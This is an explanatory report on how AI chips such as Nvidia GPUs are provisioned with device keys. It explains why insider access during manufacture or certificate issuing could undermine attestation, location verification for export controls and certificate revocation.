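# Manufacturer key provisioning and insider threats to chip attestation

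## What does chip attestation take on trust?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the US company Nvidia designs. Many AI chips can prove their identity remotely. Each of these holds a secret number, its device key, and uses it to sign statements, called attestations, about what the chip is and what state it is in. Cloud customers can use attestations to check that their data is going to genuine, unaltered hardware. Regulators hope to use them to find out where exported chips have gone.

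Before a chip ships, someone creates its device key, places it in the chip and certifies it, a process called provisioning. An attestation is no more trustworthy than the process that provisioned its key. The vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip, is usually in charge, but the work can run through factories, contractors and signing systems in several countries, and people operate all of them.

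### One challenge, one signature

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the secret key and can give the public key to anyone. The owner can use the secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Computing the secret key from the public key is infeasible if the keys are long enough and whoever made the pair chose the secret key well.

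Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a machine abroad contains a genuine chip. The regulator's computer is the verifier, and the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip joins the nonce to a report on its own state, such as which firmware (built-in software) it is running, and signs the two together with its device key or with another key that the device key has certified.
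3. The chip sends back the report, the signature and a certificate.
4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the signature fits the public key in the certificate, and that the certificate itself is good.

Let *n* be the nonce and *m* the report. The chip uses its secret key *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n*‖*m*). The verifier uses the public key *pk* to compute Verify(*pk*, *n*‖*m*, *s*), which returns true only if *s* came from the matching *sk*. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old response, since nobody can have signed the number before the verifier chose it. Nvidia provides a command-line tool that works this way. The user can supply a nonce, and the tool returns evidence and a certificate for each GPU. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result that a verifier receives, which include the nonce and an overall true-or-false verdict.

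The certificate is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip. The CA signs it with the secret half of its own key pair, called the issuing key. To check the signature, the verifier needs the CA's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root that the verifier has to take on trust. For AI chips the root usually belongs to the vendor, and Nvidia runs a certificate system for its devices called Device Identity Services.

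Anyone who can use an issuing key can certify anything, so careful organisations keep issuing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant machines that sign on request and never release the key. An HSM makes it very hard for an employee to steal the key, but it offers much less protection against an employee who is authorised to request signatures and submits a bad request.

### What the signature leaves open

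A valid reply proves that someone able to use the secret key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, and that someone able to use the issuing key had earlier certified the matching public key. The verifier also wants to conclude that exactly one physical object can make these signatures and that the object is a genuine chip, but nothing in the exchange proves either. A laptop with a copy of the key can make equally valid signatures, and a certificate for a key that was never inside any chip passes the same checks.

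So the verifier has to make assumptions about what happened during manufacture. The first is that the secret was unpredictable. A well-made 256-bit secret is one of about 10^77 possibilities, too many for anyone to search. If a faulty or doctored generator can produce only four billion different secrets, an attacker with an ordinary computer can try them all without stealing anything.

The verifier also has to believe that nobody kept a copy of the chip's secret. This matters most when a machine outside the chip creates the secret and writes it in, because the secret then exists in at least two places for a while. Someone has to delete every copy outside the chip, and it is hard to show afterwards that they did.

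Finally, the CA must have issued certificates only to genuine chips. This can fail even if every genuine chip generated its own secret correctly and never leaked it, because someone who tricks or bribes the CA can get it to certify a key pair generated on a desktop computer.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) gives a similar list of six assumptions for trusted execution environments, the sealed-off areas of a processor that attestation is often used to verify. They include trusting that the chip's root secret did not leak during manufacture, that the manufacturer does not know the attestation keys, and that the finished chip matches a secure design. The list does not separately include the proper issuing of certificates, which falls under a general assumption that nobody can forge attestations. Bellemare writes for blockchain developers,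 who would like to trust no manufacturer at all, whereas a regulator or a cloud customer will often be content to trust the vendor as a company.

Someone who trusts a company may still not trust everyone who works for it or supplies it. Bellemare quotes an earlier work on outsourced manufacturing: "It takes only one malicious employee to compromise the security of a component". The passage is about hidden changes to a chip's circuits, but the point seems to apply to keys too, perhaps more strongly. Copying a key leaves the chip unchanged, so inspecting the chip under a microscope would reveal nothing wrong.

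### Timing a reply to locate a chip

Attestation by itself does not show where a chip is. The leading proposal for finding out is to measure how long the chip takes to exchange messages with servers at known places, called landmarks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several methods and favours this one. Each landmark exchanges a cryptographic challenge and response with the chip and times the round trip. The institute notes that GPS, by contrast, can be faked with about $200 of equipment.

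The method relies on the limited speed of signals in optical fibre, which is roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total. Whatever replied is therefore within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip look more distant, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. In practice the estimates are coarse. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the technique, and warns that a well-equipped adversary with private fibre could beat the delays a verifier would expect from ordinary internet traffic. The estimates may still be good enough to tell one country from another.

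The timing check measures the distance to whatever device signed the response, which is certain to be the chip only if nothing else can sign with its key. If a small computer in Kuala Lumpur holds a copy of the key, the chip will appear to be in Kuala Lumpur even while it runs somewhere else. A smuggler without the key would have to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for its answer, and the extra travel time would be detectable. Better clocks and more landmarks make forwarding easier to detect, but they don't help detect a copied key. IAPS also recommends a central registry of chips, but this would not expose the copy as long as the answers kept coming from the registered location.

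*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that timed messages are the most workable remote method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. However, it finds that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET wants a third party certified by the US government to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would remove one reason to doubt the timings, but the third party would presumably still have to trust the vendor about the keys.

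### Why the question is pressing

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this remark with a long list of smuggling cases. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were, regrettably, being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Between these two statements, Congress came close to requiring some form of chip tracking.

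Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that Senate leaders would add the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the final defence package. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package and negotiators expected to release its text within days, so the wording could still change.

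The committee's version of the Chip Security Act does not require chips to perform attestation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses, under which the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and timed pings. A company attestation here is a firm's own declaration and involves no cryptography.

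The bill requires the mechanism to use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which favours features that chips already have. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in its processors. If Commerce chooses pings, the checks will probably rely on keys that factories provisioned years earlier, under the precautions of the time.

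On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips. It had earlier presented the service as optional. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, uses the records in its audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for operators that decline.

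Fleet Intelligence seems to depend heavily on device keys to establish a GPU's identity, but only on newer chips. In its technical introduction to the service, Nvidia describes a software agent on the host computer that collects measurements from the GPU. The measurements are signed "using on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust", and an Nvidia server compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Certificates cannot sign anything, so presumably a secret key in the GPU signs, and its certificate chains up to Nvidia's root. Nvidia does not specify there whether this is the device key itself or another key that the device key has certified. An older product page makes this reading slightly less certain, because Nvidia wrote there that the agent "gathers and signs" the evidence.

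Fleet Intelligence offers this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper chips without attestation, even though Nvidia's command-line tool can obtain evidence and a certificate from a Hopper GPU. The service therefore presumably has to accept whatever identity the host software reports for Hopper machines.

It is less clear what location checks take on trust. In version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, which predates the new requirement, an operator enrols each machine with a token and then manually assigns it to a "compute zone" such as a data centre or a country. The guide mentions an integrity check on the GPU but describes no check on location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system infers location from server telemetry and communication delays. It is unclear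 whether the GPU signs the timed messages. If it does not, the location result depends on the host's software reporting accurately, even if the device key was provisioned perfectly.

### Who could break the assumptions

An insider threat to provisioning can come from anyone with authorised access to the chip, its key or its certificate before the chip reaches its buyer. These insiders include the engineers who design the key generator, the staff who run the CA and its HSMs, and the contractors who maintain factory software. They also include workers at the packaging and test houses that enclose and check the finished silicon, often under contract in another country, and at the firms that assemble servers. Some might act for money or conviction and others under threat, and a government might pressure a whole company.

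Security researchers distinguish an "honest but curious" manufacturer, which builds the chip as designed but tries to read its secrets, from a malicious one, which alters the design. Insiders can be of either kind. A technician might copy keys from a test station without changing the product, or an engineer might weaken the random number generator in every unit. Neither has to defeat the chip's defences, because both act before those defences are complete. An outsider with a finished chip can try to extract its key by physical attack, but that normally yields one chip's key at a time, whereas a provisioning line handles the keys for a whole product.

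## How does a key get into a chip?

Nvidia has published little about how it provisions its GPUs, but two open-source hardware projects have described their own processes in detail. OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip, and Caliptra is a security block that companies can build into a larger chip. The main documents, OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, are a good guide to what a careful manufacturer would do, but they are not evidence of what any GPU maker does.

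### From wafer to server

An AI accelerator begins in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC, of Taiwan. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, which holds dozens of these chips. The chips have no power at this point, and they all come from the same pattern, so the foundry cannot yet give each one its own key. Any secret in the pattern is the same in every chip. In Caliptra, for example, the password that first opens a new chip for testing is part of the circuit, so anyone with the full design could presumably find it.

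At wafer test, the foundry or a test contractor touches fine needles to each chip's contacts and powers it up for the first time. In OpenTitan's process, the test machine sends the chip an unlock password, called a token, then calibrates it and checks that it works. The machine also writes a permanent 256-bit identifier, which works like a serial number and isn't secret. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, half of the identifier records where the hardware came from and half depends on the product. The machine can also write new tokens and lock the chip's test functions before the chip goes to the next site. These tokens reach the chip unencrypted, so the test site could learn them.

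The wafers then go to a packaging and test house, which cuts them up and mounts the good chips in packages. An AI accelerator usually shares its package with stacks of fast memory. Packaging is mostly mechanical. The chip needs power only for occasional checks, and nobody needs to read or write anything connected with the key.

The key normally goes in at final test, at least in the two open designs. The packaged chip sits powered on in a socket. The test machine reopens it with a token, runs the remaining tests, sets the options for the product, provisions the key and loads the first firmware. CHIPS Alliance describes the whole sequence as if it happened at final test, but notes that a manufacturer can choose another stage.

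Caliptra limits what the test machine can do by moving the chip through lifecycle states. A raw chip allows almost no access. In the test-unlocked states, the machine can reach the debug ports and the circuits that expose the chip's internal values. The chip then moves to a manufacturing state, which closes the internal test circuits but lets the machine write the device secret. The production state closes the debug ports too, and an engineer needs a signed authorisation to reopen them. The chip records each move permanently and cannot go back. This order improves security because the machine has its widest access before the chip holds a secret.

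After final test, a contract manufacturer solders the package onto a circuit board and powers it up to check the connections. The manufacturer may also load firmware and record serial numbers. By now the GPU's secret should be in place and locked, but other parts of the board can have their own keys. Some Nvidia boards, for example, carry a separate security chip from Microchip that checks the GPU's early firmware.

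A server maker finally combines the boards with processors, network cards and power supplies, and tests the complete machine at length. The server maker can update firmware, read certificates and request attestations without access to a secret key. In OpenTitan's design, the buyer can add its own certificate and secrets, in the factory or after delivery. The chip must first prove its identity with the certificate its maker installed.

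*ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, estimates that up to ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

### Storing a secret in fuses

An ordinary memory chip can hold a key, but anyone who can write to the memory can replace the key. Chip designers therefore often use electronic fuses, tiny links that a burst of current changes permanently. Each fuse stores one bit, which in Caliptra starts at zero. The test machine sets the required bits to one and can then lock a group of fuses against further writing.

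A write lock stops someone from changing the secret but not from copying it, so the chip also has to block reading. Usually only one small security circuit can read the fuses, and the rest of the chip has to request signatures from it. Flashbots warns that blown fuses are relatively large features, so they are hard to protect from someone who opens the chip and examines it. An insider at the factory could avoid having to open the chip by copying the secret before it reaches the fuses.

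Instead of storing the device key, many chips store a random number, here called the device secret, and compute the key from it when they need it. This gives little protection against theft, because anyone who has the device secret can compute the key too.

### Making the secret outside the chip

In key injection, a machine outside the chip makes the secret. The simplest method is for the test machine to write secrets from a file into one chip after another. This is cheap and lets the vendor prepare keys in advance, but everyone who handles the file can copy it.

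OpenTitan's version is more careful. It relies on a provisioning appliance, a server on the factory floor with an HSM attached. OpenTitan treats the foundry and the packaging and test house as untrustworthy with secrets, and the appliance is the only machine on the floor that it does trust. Injection then works as follows:

1. The test machine unlocks the chip and loads a provisioning program. The chip checks the program's signature before running it.
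2. The chip creates a temporary key pair. It sends out the temporary public key *pk* and its identifier *id*, along with a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *pk*‖*id*). The tag is a checksum that only someone with the authentication key *k* can compute, and the chip and the appliance both have *k*.
3. The appliance checks the tag. If it is wrong, provisioning stops.
4. The appliance generates the device secret and a certificate, encrypts both with *pk*, and passes them to the test machine.
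5. The test machine forwards the encrypted package to the chip, which decrypts it and stores the secret.
6. The chip computes its identity key, checks the public half against the certificate and reports the result to the test machine.

The encryption protects the secret from the test machine and its operators, but not from the appliance, which created the secret and briefly held it unencrypted. Flashbots rejects injection altogether because whoever generates a key can keep a copy. The objection is fair if the goal is to trust no one, but the amount of trust that injection requires varies a lot. Far fewer people have a chance to copy a secret when an HSM creates, encrypts and erases it than when it is stored in a file on a factory server.

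### Making the secret inside the chip

In on-chip generation, the chip makes its own secret. A circuit called a true random number generator measures unpredictable electrical noise and turns it into random bits. OpenTitan also supports this method. The chip stores the bits in its fuses and other protected storage, locks them, then computes its public key and sends it to the appliance. The appliance signs a certificate for the public key and returns the certificate to the chip. If everything works, no machine outside the chip ever has the secret.

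Engineers need to read the random number generator's output to test it. If the same path stays open while the chip generates its real secret, the test machine can read the secret too. Flashbots suggests connecting the secret's storage so that only the generator can write to it, and only after every other means of reading the generator has been switched off.

The other danger is a bad random number generator. Flashbots points out that inspectors can sample the output and check its distribution. This would catch a broken generator, but probably not a cleverly doctored one. An engineer could replace the noise with the output of a cipher whose key they know. The bits would pass any ordinary statistical test, but the engineer could predict every one.

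Keys generated on-chip also have to be certified. The appliance receives a public key and has to decide whether it came from a genuine chip. OpenTitan again uses a tag computed with the shared authentication key *k*. Caliptra attaches a tag to its certificate request, and an HSM checks the tag before signing. So even a factory that never handles a device key has to protect some other secret. Someone who obtained *k* could get a certificate for a key made elsewhere, without stealing anything from a chip.

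OpenTitan does not publish how the chip and the appliance come to share *k*. It does state that it assumes the foundry will not collude with the packaging and test house to attack this step, although the designers have considered some partial defences. The security of this step therefore depends partly on keeping the two firms separate.

### Using the silicon's own irregularities

No factory can make two chips exactly alike. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns the small differences between chips into a secret. In one common type, the chip switches on a block of memory cells and reads the value each cell settles at. Slight differences between the transistors push some cells towards 0 and others towards 1. The resulting pattern is different in each chip but nearly the same every time that chip's cells are switched on.

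A key must be exactly right, because one wrong bit produces a completely different result. The chip therefore needs extra information, called helper data, to correct the errors. Suppose five cells first give the pattern *w* = 10110. The chip picks a random bit, say 1, and repeats it five times to get *c* = 11111. It then stores the helper value *h* = *w* ⊕ *c* = 01001, where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the two patterns differ.

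Later, one cell gives the wrong value and the chip reads *w′* = 10010. It computes *w′* ⊕ *h* = 11011. The correct result must be all zeros or all ones, so the chip takes the majority and recovers 11111. XORing this with *h* restores the original pattern, 11111 ⊕ 01001 = 10110. The chip computes the key from many such groups.

The helper value need not be secret, but it reveals some information about the pattern. Someone who knows that *h* is 01001 can narrow the pattern from 32 possibilities to two. Designers compensate by using many more cells than the key has bits.

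A PUF is attractive because it stores no secret while the chip is off. Supporters also argue that opening the chip to examine the circuit would disturb it and destroy the secret. At the factory, though, a PUF has much the same weakness as a random number generator. If the test machine can read the raw pattern during the first measurement, somebody can keep a copy.

The three methods compare like this:

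| Method | Where the secret exists | Who could copy it | What the factory sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key injection | In the machine that makes it, possibly in transit or backups, and in the chip | People who control that machine or its files, and anyone who handles the secret unencrypted | Public key or certificate, with the chip's identifier. A shared-secret system also needs the secret itself |
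| On-chip generation | In the chip only, if the design works | A designer who can predict the generator, or a tester who can read the secret before the chip locks it | Public key and identifier, with evidence that they came from a genuine chip |
| PUF | In the physical pattern, and briefly in the chip's memory during use | A tester who can read the raw pattern, or a designer who leaves a way to read it | The same as for on-chip generation, plus helper data if the chip does not store it |

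Flashbots favours combining a random number generator with a PUF, and suggests waiting to generate the key until the chip reaches its operator, so that earlier handlers would have no key to copy. But the vendor would still need some way to recognise the chip as genuine before certifying the new key. If it relied on a secret installed at the factory, earlier handlers could copy that secret instead.

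The data the factory sends back depends on the kind of cryptography as well as the method. A draft by the IRTF, a research body for internet technology, contrasts public-key identities with the shared secrets in SIM cards. With a shared secret, the party checking the identity needs its own copy, so the design includes a key database.

### One secret, many keys

Firmware changes over a chip's life, and attestations have to show which version is running. Many chips handle this with the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry group called the Trusted Computing Group. At startup, the chip takes one permanent device secret and mixes in a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* builds on this standard.

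Let *S*₀ be the device secret, *F* a one-way function, and H(*c*₁) the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the first piece of firmware. Before running that firmware, the chip computes

*S*₁ = *F*(*S*₀, H(*c*₁)).

It then blocks access to *S*₀ and gives only *S*₁ to the firmware. The next stage works the same way:

*S*₂ = *F*(*S*₁, H(*c*₂)).

Each stage can compute a key pair from its own secret. It uses its private key to certify the next stage's public key, often recording the firmware hash in the certificate. A verifier can follow these certificates back to the one the factory issued.

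Changing the first piece of firmware changes *S*₁ and every key that depends on it. An attacker who steals *S*₂ from running firmware cannot compute *S*₀ from it, and a firmware update will replace the stolen secret. DICE therefore defends well against many faults that appear after manufacture.

It gives no such protection if an insider copied *S*₀ at the factory. The hashes are not secret, because verifiers need them for comparison, so anyone with *S*₀ and a copy of the firmware can compute the later keys. A firmware update would not help, since the thief could compute the new keys too.

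### Nvidia's five GPU certificates

The best public description of the GPU chain comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper from IBM and Ohio State University. The team examined Nvidia's H100 GPU by intercepting its certificates and attestation reports on the host computer. The chain has five certificates, here in order from the top:

1. The **root certificate** contains the public key of Nvidia's root CA. Nvidia signs it with the matching secret key.
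2. The **model certificate** belongs to an authority below the root.
3. The **provisioner certificate** belongs to the authority that certifies individual GPUs.
4. The **device identity certificate** contains the public key of one particular GPU. The provisioner authority signs it.
5. The **attestation certificate** contains the public half of the key that signs attestation reports. The GPU signs this certificate itself, with its device identity key.

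The GPU supplies the bottom two certificates, and Nvidia's driver software supplies the other three. A verifier uses a trusted local copy of the root certificate rather than the driver's copy, because a compromised driver could substitute its own. It checks the signatures up the chain and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

If these checks succeed, the verifier requests an attestation report and checks its signature with the key in the attestation certificate. The report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with the values Nvidia publishes for the relevant driver and firmware versions.

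The most important link for provisioning is between the provisioner authority and the device identity certificate, because it connects a company-wide signing system to one physical GPU. Many GPUs can share everything above this link, and each GPU produces everything below it without the factory's help.

The device identity key corresponds to what the first section called the device key. Gu and colleagues write that it is "burned into the key fuse during silicon manufacturing" and that only one security processor in the GPU can read it. They add that the GPU computes the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with firmware measurements, much as in DICE. If so, a copy of the fused secret would be enough to compute both keys.

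These details are uncertain. The researchers could not see inside the closed parts of the GPU and relied partly on Nvidia's patents, which describe a wide range of possible designs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their work, gives a slightly different account, in which the GPU derives the attestation key from measurements of security fuses set at the factory. Nvidia's own sources also differ on which processor produces the reports, though this matters little to a customer. The patents name SEC2, while a company talk names the Foundation Security Processor.

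### Nvidia's network products

Nvidia has published more about the chips that connect GPUs to one another. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificate chain of BlueField-3, an Nvidia network card with its own processors. The top three certificates come with the firmware image. Nvidia provisions the fourth during production and stores it in write-protected memory. The card generates the fifth and sixth each time it starts, under the DICE scheme, and signs its measurements with the key that the sixth certifies. The fifth includes a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth includes a hash of the main firmware.

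The ConnectX-7 network card works almost the same way, but Nvidia lists three certificates, rather than two, that the card generates at start-up. The newer ConnectX-9 also has some certificates in the firmware, one from manufacturing, and the rest generated at start-up. This shows when the certificates appear, but not how the secret behind the fourth one gets into the card.

BlueField-3 and both ConnectX cards also let customers add their own certificate chains, which could reduce customers' dependence on Nvidia's issuing keys. This would not help if an insider had copied the card's underlying secret and the customer's certificate covered a key derived from that secret.

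The most detailed information about factories concerns the switch trays that link GPUs in large systems. Each tray includes a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs reports about the computer around it. Nvidia (2026) lists a root authority, a TPM authority below it at the company's headquarters, and provisioning authorities below that for the manufacturing facilities. The provisioning authorities directly certify the attestation keys in the TPMs.

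So the device certificates for these trays are signed in the name of particular facilities. This means a factory does not need to wait for headquarters to approve every device, but also that several issuing keys can create valid identities. Nvidia does not specify in the list whether each key is stored at its facility or whether staff there only have remote access to it.

The TPM also arrives with a separate endorsement key certified by its manufacturer. This key can decrypt messages but not sign them. A CA can send the TPM an encrypted challenge, and a correct answer shows that the TPM has the endorsement key. The evidence that the TPM is genuine therefore depends partly on another company's provisioning process.

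In its overview of the same switch system, Nvidia states that the private identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". Nvidia is claiming that nobody else has a copy, but only for the switch trays, and the overview doesn't explain how Nvidia achieves this. The GPU chain also has a provisioner authority, but the similar name is weak evidence that it too consists of separate authorities for separate factories, because Nvidia could easily have organised GPUs differently.

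### Two secrets in one Intel chip

A manufacturer may or may not keep a copy of a secret it fuses into a chip. The original design of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create protected areas inside a processor, put two root secrets into fuses. Intel kept a copy of one and says it deleted every copy of the other.

Intel kept a copy of each processor's secret, the root provisioning key. According to *Key Derivation*, a page in an online guide to confidential computing, Intel generated the key at random in an HSM at a secure offline facility, built it into the processor's fuses and stored all such keys in secure databases. Intel needed the copies because, in the original system, a new processor had to contact Intel and prove that it was genuine before it could receive an attestation key. Intel's service used its copy of the processor's key to check the proof.

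The proof also covered the processor's software. Intel's architecture team explained on the company's support forum that an outdated processor might report a false version, so the processor had to prove to Intel that it was both genuine and up to date. The database was therefore in active use for attestation, not a leftover backup. It was also an obvious target because it covered many processors.

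The other secret was the root seal key, which protects data that the processor stores for later use. Intel addressed a customer's concern about how this key stays private in a support article last reviewed in July 2024. It says that it puts a random key into the processor's fuses and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". Customers have to trust Intel on this, because they can't inspect every system that handled the key, let alone prove that no employee copied it before it was removed.

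Intel later introduced a data-centre design that lets other organisations verify attestations. On the support forum, Danko cited an Intel paper in which the attestation key derives from a seal key, and asked where the seal key comes from. The reply said that seal keys derive from the root seal key. If the paper and the reply are both right, Intel's database alone is not enough to compute these attestation keys.

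The processor proves that an attestation key is its own with a provisioning certification key that Intel has certified. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that this key derives from both root secrets. If so, a thief with the database would still lack the seal key needed to derive it. However, Intel would have to calculate or collect the matching public key before deleting the seal key, or get the public key from the processor later. In the original design, the provisioning key needed only the secret that Intel kept. heise online reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key, so it is unclear whether Intel still keeps a copy of that key for new processors.

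### What Nvidia has left open

For GPUs, the public evidence is thinner still. Nvidia's own white paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, refers to "the key fused onto the GPU" without describing how it got there. At least four questions about it remain unanswered:

- whether the GPU generates the secret itself or receives it from another machine
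- whether the fusing happens at wafer test, final test or some other stage, and which company carries it out
- whether a copy of the secret, or of a master secret that could recreate it, remains anywhere outside the GPU
- where the provisioner authority's issuing key is, and who can ask it for a signature

Nvidia has less reason than Intel originally had to keep copies of its chips' keys, because its GPUs prove their identity with public-key signatures. Everything that Nvidia and the researchers have described is consistent with on-chip key generation, but also with injection from a well-protected HSM or from a database that still exists.

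Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a computer's owner at first trusts the hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and that attestation then confirms it. Attestation can reasonably confirm firmware versions and security settings, which the GPU can measure and report, but not how the key was handled, because an attestation made with a copied key would look exactly the same as one from the real chip.

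## What could someone do with stolen keys or signing power, and can it be undone?

A thief who copies one chip's device key can impersonate that chip, while one who copies an issuing key can invent any number of fake chips. Both can produce attestations that pass every signature check, but they leave different traces, and the vendor can repair the damage from a stolen issuing key much more completely than the damage from a stolen device key.

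### Copied and invented identities

Suppose a smuggler copies a real chip's device key onto a laptop. The laptop can then present the chip's genuine certificate, and its public key matches the one in the production records, so comparing the attestation with those records doesn't reveal the copy. A verifier is most likely to catch the copy if the original chip is still in use and answers the same verifier. The chip may then appear to be in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt within the same minute, or to be running two firmware versions at once.

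This only works if the original keeps reporting. A victim of key theft will probably leave the chip connected, but a smuggler who owns chip 4071 can stop it from reporting and use the laptop to respond in its place. Two verifiers could also each see only one of the pair if they don't share their results.

Experience with Android phones suggests that copied keys are usually detected through heavy reuse. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for services that rely on Android attestation, community reports suggest that Google often revokes leaked keys within days to a couple of weeks once they are widely traded. A smuggler who used each copied key for only one chip would give investigators much less to notice.

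A thief with the issuing key can invent a chip identity by creating a new key pair and certifying it as, say, chip 9,000,001. No genuine chip has that identity, so the fake won't conflict with one, but anyone who looks it up in complete production records will find it missing.

An attacker can also combine the two. Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, points out that someone with a CA's key can forge a certificate that ties an existing identity to the attacker's own key pair. The certificate would name chip 4071 but contain the attacker's public key. A verifier that checks only the serial number would find chip 4071 in the production records and accept the certificate. Those records therefore need to include each chip's public key as well as its serial number.

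### Asking whether a certificate is still good

A vendor that learns of a theft can revoke the affected certificates, which means telling verifiers to stop trusting them before they expire. It can publish a list of revoked certificates or run a server that answers questions about individual ones. The usual standard for such a server is Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, or OCSP for short. A check goes like this:

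1. The verifier sends the server the certificate's serial number, details of the CA that issued it and, optionally, a nonce.
2. The server looks up the certificate and signs an answer, which is "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
3. The verifier checks the server's signature, the nonce and the date of the answer. It rejects the certificate if the answer is "revoked".

Nvidia's GPU verifier checks whether certificates in the GPU's chain have been revoked. Its result fields include the revocation server's answer, whether the nonce matched, whether the server's signature was valid and the reason for any revocation. The verifier also warns about certificates on hold, a temporary form of revocation that would be useful while the vendor investigates a suspected theft. The Android Developers Blog (2019) describes a similar distinction in Google's public list for Android, which marks keys as permanently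 revoked or temporarily suspended and gives separate reason codes for a compromised key and a compromised CA.

Santesson and colleagues define the answer "good" to mean, at a minimum, that no current certificate with the requested serial number is revoked. It does not necessarily mean that the CA ever issued such a certificate. Markham (2011) looked up this definition and responded "Wow, that sucks" in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a mailing-list discussion of a break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. A server may answer "revoked" for a number that the CA has no record of issuing, but the standard makes this optional, and some servers only check the list of revoked certificates.

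An invented chip could pass such a check until someone discovered the forgery. Nvidia's list of fields includes the three possible answers but does not specify which one the server returns for a serial number that Nvidia never issued. The server could catch many invented identities automatically if it checks a complete record of issued certificates, but if it checks only a list of revoked ones, it will catch none until someone reports them.

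Verifiers also have to decide whether to accept a chip when they can't get an answer about its revocation status. If they do, an attacker who controls the network can get a revoked chip accepted by faking an OCSP error message, such as a request to try again later, because these messages aren't signed. Rejecting the chip prevents this but makes every chip depend on the vendor's server staying up.

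A thief with an issuing key may be able to interfere with revocation. The standard lets a CA appoint a separate status server by certifying that server's key, so in principle the thief could appoint one too. Richardson notes that the thief can also revoke genuine devices where verifiers rely on revocation lists signed with the stolen key. The vendor's best response is to revoke the issuing certificate, because a higher authority vouches for its status and the thief does not have that authority's key.

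### New certificates and new secrets

Revocation removes trust from genuine chips as well as forgeries. The vendor can sometimes restore trust in a genuine chip by re-certifying it, which means signing a new certificate for the same public key. This works if the certificate was the problem and nobody else has the chip's secret. If someone has copied the secret, they can use the new certificate to impersonate the chip.

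New certificates are easy to deliver because they are not secret. In some systems that Richardson describes, the other party looks up a device's certificate in a database by serial number rather than reading it from the device. A vendor could re-certify a chip whose certificate memory is permanently locked this way, although verifiers might need new software to find the replacement.

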